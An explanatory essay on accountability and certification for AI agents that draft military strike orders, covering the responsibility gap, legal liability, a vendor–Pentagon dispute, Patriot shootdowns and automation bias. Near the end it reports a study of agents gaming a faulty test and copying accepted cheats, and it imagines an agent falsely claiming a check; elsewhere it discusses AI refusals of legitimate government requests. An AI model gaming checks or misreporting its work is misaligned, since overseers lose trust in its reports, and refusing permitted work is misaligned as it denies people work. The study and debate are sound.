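Many people usually contribute to a strike. Miller describes a soldier who reports a man digging by a road, analysts who study drone video and conclude that he is planting a bomb, a commander who gives the order and an operator who fires. In Miller's view they are jointly responsible for the death, so each shares responsibility for the whole outcome rather than a fraction of it. In the bridge example, those jointly responsible would include the planner, the commander, the official who certified the agent and perhaps whoever approved the latest model.

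Miller adds that institutions can assign such duties before anything goes wrong, and could be criminally liable as institutions when their members jointly fail. This is a practical answer to the gap, but it only works if someone has assigned the duties. Otherwise the planner and the official will both have some grounds for deflecting blame, the planner because the agent had a certificate and the official because the commander was supposed to check.

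Human mistakes in war often go unpunished too, so no army could fight a just war if that required punishment for every wrongful death. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had mistaken the hospital for a Taliban-held building. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, on the ground that nobody had meant to hit a hospital. After the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown over Iraq, only one officer faced a court martial, which acquitted him.

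Sparrow anticipated this objection. He accepts that nobody can fairly answer for some accidents, and objects only to weapons for which this is typically the case. The Kunduz case fits his distinction fairly well, since investigators could at least establish who had misidentified the building and ask them why. After the bridge strike, they could question the commander about the decision to sign, but if they could question the agent about its mistake at all, they could not have much confidence in its reply.

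Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject the first step. They argue that the crucial moral question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, not whether someone can answer for each death. On that view, an agent that made strikes safer for civilians could be permissible even if some of its errors were nobody's fault. Sparrow, in a later article on robots and respect, accepted that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings was stronger than critics had acknowledged, though he still thought such targeting disrespected the enemy's humanity.

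The responsibility gap is therefore a weak reason to ban an agent whose orders a commander signs, but a much better reason to decide who will answer for which errors before certifying the agent.

### Is the commander criminally responsible?

Lawyers already have a doctrine for superiors whose subordinates commit crimes. Under command responsibility, a commander is criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes that he or she knew or should have known about. The exact wording varies between treaties and courts, but the main elements are much the same:

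| Element | A captain commits a war crime | The staff agent drafts an unlawful order |
|---|---|---|
| The superior has effective control over a subordinate | Yes, through orders and discipline | Control, yes, but over software and not a person |
| The subordinate commits a crime | Yes | No, because the agent has no criminal intent |
| The superior knew or should have known | Depends on reports and warnings | Depends on test results, logs and earlier errors |
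| The superior failed to prevent or punish it | Possible | Can fail to prevent it, but never had the power to punish |

The doctrine of command responsibility fails at its second element, which requires a crime by a subordinate. A war crime needs a guilty state of mind, and Miller argues that AI systems don't have intentions, only functional states comparable to those of the immune system. Some philosophers would dispute that, but no court has convicted a program. Without a subordinate's crime, the commander can't be liable for failing to stop one. NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum that keeps commanders accountable for some uses of AI, doesn't make an agent's act a crime.

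The commander could still be guilty as the person who ordered the attack. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points out that lawyers have long dealt with people who direct others to do wrong, and recommends the legal scholar Neha Jain's survey of the relevant doctrines. If a commander used the agent to produce a pretext for bombing the market, the agent's lack of intent would not excuse the commander, just as a child's innocence would not excuse a commander who tricked the child into carrying a bomb.

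The bridge case is harder because the commander meant no harm and didn't know about the market. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge. Some courts accept recklessness, but carelessness usually isn't enough. American military law has a lesser offence, dereliction of duty, which covers neglect. A prosecutor could argue that a commander who signs forty orders in an hour has neglected the duty to check them.

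Certification would make the case against a commander harder to prove. If a competent authority had approved the agent for this work, the commander could reasonably claim to have relied on that approval. The more the issuer of a certificate promises, the more responsibility shifts from the user to the issuer. If a military certified an agent without making the certifying official answerable, it would weaken the commander's accountability without making anyone else accountable.

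### Can victims hold the maker liable?

The maker is the obvious party to answer for a defective weapon. Outside the military, people injured by a defective product can usually sue the manufacturer over its design, its construction or a missing warning, but American defence contractors have much more protection from such suits.

The leading case is *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, drowned when his helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia, and his father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward against the water. The Supreme Court held that a contractor isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved "reasonably precise" specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government didn't.

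Nobody has written precise specifications for choosing targets, so the staff agent's maker might not meet the first two conditions. The maker would probably avoid liability for the bridge anyway. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Relatives sued the government and companies that had helped to build the ship's Aegis air-defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court threw out both sets of claims because they arose from combat.

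The victims of a mistaken strike therefore have little hope of recovering anything from the company, however badly the model performed. The Pentagon has more power, because it can write warranties into a contract, refuse to pay or buy from someone else. The contractor's duty to warn is still useful, because a company that knows its model ignores market days has to tell the buyer. If the buyer then uses the model for the same purpose, the buyer takes on most of the responsibility, as Sparrow's second step implies.

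### Who formed the agent's judgment?

A captain may have spent four years at a military academy and ten more in units where senior officers corrected, promoted or passed over their juniors. The military chose what to teach and which habits to reward, so it alone is to blame if its captains regularly ignore civilians.

An AI agent gets most of its character from the company that trains it. The D.C. Circuit's September 2026 ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* describes how Anthropic trains Claude to conform to a constitution, a document of principles such as balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm. Amodei, the company's chief executive, has written that this training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". A military academy tries to give cadets roughly the same things, but a contractor chooses the agent's values before the military receives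 it.

Every model has this problem, including models whose makers publish no constitution. Developers must reward some answers over others, so they choose a model's character even when they train it to always obey the user. The Pentagon can write instructions for an agent, train a model further on its own examples or pay a company to do so, but it would still be adjusting a character that somebody else formed.

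The contractor's choices can interfere with ordinary government work. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The California court found no sign that anyone at the agency suspected malice. Anthropic worked with the agency on a fix, but a headquarters at war might not have time to do the same.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

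In 2026, this question of whose values to give a military model led to a lawsuit. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those two.

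When Defense Secretary Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which can exclude a company from defense contracts, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

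Anthropic refused on 26 February. It said in its statement that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that today's AI was too unreliable to power them. It added that such weapons could not be relied on for "the critical judgment that our highly trained, professional troops exhibit every day". It had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability. It is not clear that its objection would have covered the staff agent, whose orders a commander signs.

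The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He made the designation formal on 3 March. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) notes that he quickly signed a deal with OpenAI.

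Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, gave the government's reasons in a memo. He warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also wrote that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operations, and later explained that he meant its offer to let the Pentagon call and ask for exceptions to the two restrictions. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

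Hegseth had relied on two laws, so the case went to two courts. In California on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic. The law before her covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she read it as aimed at covert acts, not at a company that openly insists on contract terms. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it can't see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon installs it, and that the Pentagon and its contractors test each new version before using it. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

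In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when a vendor they depend on keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer had supported the government in the other case.

In that case, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The law it applied is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, and the majority held that good intentions are no defence. Anthropic couldn't change an installed copy, but it would train the next one, and the Pentagon couldn't use systems that "remain trapped in amber". The majority also found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on regulation. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the law as covering deceptive acts of sabotage and warned that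 any replacement vendor would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two courts disagreed less about the technology than their rulings suggest. Anthropic can't control the copy of Claude a headquarters uses today, but it shapes the next one, which is always due soon under Hegseth's 30-day target. The same is true of any vendor. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so replacing Anthropic with a competitor doesn't remove the risk. The government's better argument is that a buyer has to rely partly on the company's good faith, because models can recognise tests and testers can't examine everything. But a company that states its restrictions openly gives the buyer less reason for suspicion than one that hides them.

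On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. In November, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing, with the September ruling still in force.

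### Should an agent refuse unlawful orders?

The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" left open what a model should do with an unlawful order. The answer is fairly clear for soldiers. American troops must obey lawful orders, and a court martial normally presumes that an order was lawful. But obeying an order is no defense if a person of ordinary sense would have known it was illegal. In 1971 a court martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering at least 22 villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, despite his claim that he had followed orders.

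The duty to refuse covers flagrant cases, such as an order to shoot prisoners. A captain who merely doubts that a strike is proportionate should raise the doubt with the commander or a military lawyer.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues similarly argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse seriously illegal actions, even when the person in charge demands them. An agent could have legal duties in this sense without having rights or being a legal person. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents so loyal that they would carry out orders human subordinates would refuse out of conscience or fear of prison, and consider them especially dangerous in government.

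A general who wants to bomb a hospital currently needs planners, lawyers and pilots to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or report it. If copies of one obedient agent replace twelve planners, the general has twelve fewer people to persuade. The threat of punishment can't deter an agent, so its designers would have to build in the restraint.

The opposing view is that only people in the chain of command should refuse orders. A captain who refuses an order can be court-martialed if it turns out to be lawful, which discourages frivolous refusals, but an agent faces no such penalty. The agent's sense of what is lawful also comes largely from an unelected company, which is the substance of Hegseth's complaint about a veto. And if one copy wrongly refuses, all of them may, which could leave a headquarters without the agents that do its planning in the middle of a battle.

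Li and colleagues found that refusals depended on the region rather than the violence, which supports some caution. An enemy could exploit a cautious agent too, by planting false reports of hospitals beside its ammunition depots.

Most of these objections concern bad refusals, which a military could limit by holding the agent to roughly the standard it applies to soldiers. The agent would decline only flagrantly illegal orders and flag doubtful ones. When it declined, it would stop and send the case to a military lawyer rather than quietly draft a worse order. Examiners could measure both wrongful refusals and wrongful compliance, using cases on which military lawyers agree. A contract for "any lawful use" would not prevent this, because the agent would be applying the law that already binds the commander, not the vendor's own policy.

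The hard cases arise when the government's lawyers approve something that most other lawyers consider a crime. A captain can refuse, and a court martial will later decide who was right. For an agent, someone has to decide in advance whether the lawyers' approval is final. If it is, the agent offers no protection against a government that breaks the law with its lawyers' help. If it isn't, the agent's training can block a decision by officials who answer to voters, at least until a person does the work instead.

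Even a refusal that a commander can overrule would make it easier to hold the commander accountable. Suppose the agent had stopped at the bridge order and logged a warning about the market, and the commander had told it to continue. The commander could no longer claim ignorance, and a prosecutor would have a record of when the warning came and who dismissed it.

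## Can the two approaches be combined?

Militaries already combine the two approaches whenever they give a tested weapon to a trained crew. Commanders normally want both because testing addresses the weapon's faults and training addresses the crew's.

### Tested weapons in trained hands

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who had both worked on Pentagon policy, described this combination in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), where they tried to define what campaigners meant by human control. They looked at how people use existing weapons, from soldiers storming a building to ships' automatic defences, and found three common features. Operators make an informed, conscious decision to use the weapon. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure the attack is lawful. The military has designed and tested the weapon, and trained its operators,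 so that they can control it effectively. A month later, CNAS's *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) added that the tests should take place in a realistic operating environment.

Someone who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light comes on doesn't meet this standard. A pilot who fires at a distant aircraft on radar does meet it, even though all the information comes from machines, because the pilot weighs that information before firing and knows the weapon's limits. A commander who signs forty of the staff agent's orders in an hour falls between the two, probably closer to the person with the button.

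Weapons testing and crew training depend on each other. Testers find the conditions in which a weapon fails, and instructors teach the crew to avoid those conditions or step in when they occur. This doesn't work if the crew never learns what the testers found or can't act on it in time.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Both things went wrong with Patriot, the US Army system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. An operator has to authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

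On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery was following its self-defence rules when it mistook the aircraft for a missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification equipment had also failed. The British inquiry's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary* listed crew training and the battery's autonomous operation among the contributory factors.

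Commanders then had crews keep their launchers on standby, to allow a second look before firing. Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) explains how this precaution failed. Electromagnetic interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found a US Navy F-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the missile shot it down. This shootdown and the earlier one killed three airmen in total.

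Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, thought the crews had done what they were trained to do. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, where far more objects could be mistaken for a missile. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles in Iraq while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. It probably stopped all nine. But two of its 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft, an 18% rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. Testing whether Patriot could hit missiles would not have revealed this problem.

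The crews were also certified for duty. Hawley writes that training before the war concentrated on getting them certified through rote drills, and taught them to trust the system. A certificate therefore showed that a crew could follow procedure, but not that it would recognise a false track. The Army later added practice in questioning the system, but in 2013 the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, still found the training inadequate for complex engagements.

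In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) puts more weight on how the military buys and develops software, and uses the Patriot shootdowns as one of four cases. The explanations are compatible. Patriot's automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence a decision, and better training couldn't have added controls that the engineers had left out.

### Can training prevent automation bias?

Two accidents can't show how often people trust a machine too much. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a simplified version of the Patriot crews' problem. Each person had seven or ten seconds per aircraft to classify ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from partly hidden pictures. In most rounds, they then got a second opinion and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the opinion came from an AI or a human analyst, whether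 they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the opinion was right.

People changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But changing an answer isn't always a mistake, since the advice may be right.

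Describing the AI as extensively tested made people slightly more likely to switch, by less than two percentage points, though its advice was no more likely to be correct. A certificate could affect planners in the same way.

A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), measured the mistakes directly by comparing 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In rounds where people could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. But both groups failed to switch to a correct answer about 45% of the time, perhaps because they distrusted the AI or were confident in their first answer.

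This evidence for training is encouraging but limited. The surveys took place three years apart, and the cadets differed from the public in many ways besides their training. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the average American service member's. The cadets were also no better at accepting good advice, which matters because dismissing a correct warning about a market is as dangerous as accepting a wrong coordinate.

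### A certificate for one role

A military could adapt the existing combination to agents by certifying one configuration for one role, much as a JTAC's letter of designation covers one job. An agent certified to search reports would need a separate certificate to propose targets, even if it used the same model. The Army ran into trouble with Patriot partly because it reused Safeguard's automatic logic in a different role.

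A role still needs a standard, and Britain has set one for self-driving vehicles without specifying what they should do at every junction. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle only if it can travel safely and legally by itself. The principles for judging this must be designed to make vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that the law already uses that benchmark for people.

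The rest of the British scheme is closer to product approval. The government authorises the vehicle, and a company is responsible for how the vehicle drives. Regulators can fine that company or suspend the authorisation.

It's too early to know how well this works. The government published draft principles in *Automated vehicles* (2026) on 17 June. There are ten, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' trade body, reports that they cover themes such as anticipating hazards and adapting to road conditions, and that the government plans to put the final version before Parliament in 2027. That would be three years after the act became law.

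A military could also require its agent to do at least as well as a careful and competent targeting officer. Nobody can write a specification for the agent, so this standard is better, but it would be harder to apply than the British one. Police and insurers record crashes, while most headquarters probably don't count their officers' bad proposals. The standard must also refer to competent officers, not just qualified ones, because when the US Navy checked newly qualified officers in 2018, examiners had concerns about most of them. American law protects defence contractors from most lawsuits, so the Pentagon would have to make the company answerable through its contract.

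Planners can also expand an agent's role by asking it to do something it wasn't certified for. If an agent is certified only to summarise reports, a tired planner may still ask it which bridge to hit, and it will probably answer. Administrators can remove the agent's access to strike order forms, but they can't easily stop it from giving an opinion on targets.

Role certificates also multiply quickly. Six headquarters with four roles each would need 24 certificates, or 288 a year if every monthly model update required new ones. The headquarters could share only the tests that don't depend on local instructions, tools or reports.

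### Authority in stages

A military could also widen an agent's authority as evidence builds up. Hawley recommends that crews develop trust in automation gradually, through experience, and separately for each kind of situation.

In 2025, Eric Bressman and colleagues proposed in JAMA Internal Medicine that regulators license some medical AI much as they license clinicians. A system would have to pass tests, work under supervision and stay within a defined scope of practice, and a regulator could discipline or suspend it. The proposal borrows mainly from how people qualify, though the licence would cover software that a company built and can change. The scheme is still only a proposal, so there are no results to report.

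Utah is trying staged authority on a small scale. In January 2026, the state announced a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system may handle that class alone. The supervised period and the malpractice insurance that Doctronic bought for the system resemble those of a junior doctor, while the fixed list of drugs is more like a product's approved uses.

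The main performance figure at launch came from the company, which reported that its AI's treatment plans matched doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. This is only indirect evidence about renewals. The threshold of 250 is also modest, because even if the doctors found no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as 1.2%, by the same calculation that applies to weapon tests. That may be acceptable for a repeat prescription that a pharmacist will also see, but it would be a poor basis for letting an agent choose targets.

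The staff agent could begin in the background, making proposals that nobody uses. It could then do work that people can check, such as finding reports, and later draft orders for targets that planners have chosen. Proposing targets would come last. A new model would return to an earlier stage, because the promotion was based on the old model's performance.

Demotion needs rules as well. After the F-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of use. Fortunately, no more missiles came. A demotion rule written beforehand would have made commanders decide what would replace Patriot.

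Suppose experienced officers check a random 300 of the agent's proposals every ten days, out of 10,000. The commander could demote the agent after one serious mistake or wait for two:

| Demote the agent after | Chance of demotion if 1% of its proposals are seriously wrong | Chance of demotion if 0.1% are |
|---|---|---|
| One mistake in 300 | 95% | 26% |
| Two mistakes in 300 | 80% | 4% |

The stricter rule would demote a fairly good agent about every 40 days, and the looser one would miss a bad agent a fifth of the time. Under either rule, a bad agent would produce about 100 seriously wrong proposals during the ten days. Checks on a sample can therefore support a decision about the agent's authority, but they can't replace the check on each order.

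### Certifying the whole staff

A military could certify the planners, the commander and the agents as one unit, as it already does with an aircraft carrier and its air wing. It could then look for problems that arise when people and software act together, even if each works as intended. In the Patriot case, the officer ordered the launchers to "ready" and the software fired, destroying an aircraft, although both had done what they were meant to do.

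A 2019 Australian paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons similarly describes a "system of control" over weapons that runs from law and design through testing, training and orders to a review after use. The system combines the legal review and testing used to approve weapons with the training and command used to manage people. The paper describes these procedures but doesn't measure how well they work. Patriot had many of the same layers of control, so a military would need to test whether one layer catches the mistakes that get through another.

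Agents also need to be tested together, because they can pick up bad behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions prohibited tricks to pass the test and required the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't do the task properly.

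When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could see their teammates' work and whether an automatic check had accepted each piece. Of the agents that saw a cheat the check had accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82% if it was already marked as accepted.

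The effect varied by model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But a military shouldn't choose an agent by brand on this basis, because Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. All of the experiments involved programming, and most used a single OpenAI model and began with a cheat the researcher had planted.

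Nobody knows whether the same thing would happen with strike orders, but a headquarters' file of signed orders is a similar shared record. Suppose one copy of the agent writes that it has checked the list of protected sites when it hasn't, and the commander signs the order. Other copies that read the file may then treat the shortcut as acceptable. Examiners could plant such an order in an exercise and see what the other copies do.

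Clearing the agents' conversations between tasks could limit the spread of cheating. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted also cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated.

Examiners should watch the people as well. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident prediction from an AI. Two planners who each pass a solo examination may therefore check less carefully once they start working with the agent. A unit exercise can reveal this, but its results become less relevant as officers move to new jobs and administrators change the agent.

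### A sample certificate

The certificate below combines all three ideas for the example staff. It is an illustration, with invented names and numbers.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Staff agent 4.2, with model version of 14 October 2026, instructions version 11 and four tools: report search, map service, list of protected sites and blank strike order. Conversations and notes cleared daily. |
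| Unit | Northern planning staff: one commander, twelve named planners and up to ten copies of the agent |
| Permitted tasks | Find and summarise reports, check coordinates, list nearby protected sites, and draft orders for targets that a planner has chosen |
| On trial | Propose targets, which planners see only after writing their own proposals |
| Prohibited | Send any order to a weapon, or work on moving targets |
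| Evidence on permitted tasks | No serious failure in 3,000 different cases that the vendor had not seen |
| Evidence on proposals | In a blind comparison, graders found serious mistakes in two of the agent's 300 proposals and three of the officers' 300 |
| Evidence on the unit | A five-day exercise with false reports, a failed database link and a bad order in the shared file. Planners caught 17 of 20 planted errors. |
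| Known limits | Tested in one region and on English reports only. Sometimes relies on an old report after a newer one has corrected it. |
| Human checks | The planner reads the latest report on civilian activity without using the agent. The commander signs no more than four orders an hour. |
| Responsible people | Colonel A. Reyes answers for the evidence and the decision to certify. The commander answers for each signed order. The vendor must report known faults within 24 hours. |
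| Suspension | Two serious mistakes in any 300 checked proposals or drafts, or one sign of deliberate cheating |
| Events that void it | A change of model, instructions or tools, a move to another region, or the replacement of more than four planners |
| Expiry | 90 days after issue |

The evidence is much stronger for the permitted tasks than for proposals. The agent had no failures in 3,000 cases of the permitted tasks, so the testers can put its error rate on similar cases below about 0.1%. It made two mistakes in 300 proposals, which is consistent with an error rate of up to about 2%. The officers' result was too similar to show whether they or the agent do better, so the agent's proposals remain on trial.

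In the bridge strike on market day, this certificate would have required a planner to choose the target and read the latest report on civilian activity, which might have revealed the new market day. If the planner skipped the report and the strike went ahead, investigators would know who had skipped which check. They would also see that Colonel Reyes had certified the agent despite knowing about its problem with outdated reports, a decision that may or may not have been reasonable.

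### Cost, delay and lost skill

Certificates like this take a lot of officers' time. If two officers each spend half an hour grading each of the 600 proposals in the blind comparison, grading takes 600 hours. With monthly model changes, that would be full-time work for nearly four experienced officers. A headquarters could cut this work by five-sixths by changing models twice a year, though it would have to do without some improvements. It could also give the agent only checkable tasks, which software can mostly grade.

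Certification also delays better models, and the Pentagon wants new ones ready within 30 days. Staged authority would partly solve this, because a new model could start searching reports within days while its target proposals were still being tested. In emergencies, a senior official could issue an interim certificate with closer supervision, as the Pentagon does for some people in nuclear jobs. But if officials did this for every update, the models in use would soon have only interim certificates.

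False assurance, the problem with the Patriot crews' certificates, is harder to deal with. Listing known faults on the certificate should help a little, if planners read it. A headquarters could also keep planting errors in the agent's draft orders, using software to block anyone from sending them. If planners caught only 12 of 20, the commander would know that their checks were missing many mistakes. Better training alone might not be enough. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, trace the problem to technical design and organisations as well as to individual users.

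Officers may also lose the skills they need to supervise the agent. Hawley warns that people who monitor automation get less practice at the job itself and are slower to notice when something goes wrong. Automation often requires more training, and simulators don't easily prepare people for extreme situations. After more than 35 years of work on such systems, Hawley was no longer sure what training would be adequate for this kind of supervision.

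A headquarters could have its officers plan without the agent one day a week. This would keep them in practice, provide fresh human proposals to compare with the agent's, and let the staff keep working if the commander suspended the agent. It would also give up a fifth of the agent's working time. Even then, officers who join in ten years may never have planned a whole campaign without an agent, yet the military would rely on them to decide what a careful and competent targeting officer would have done.
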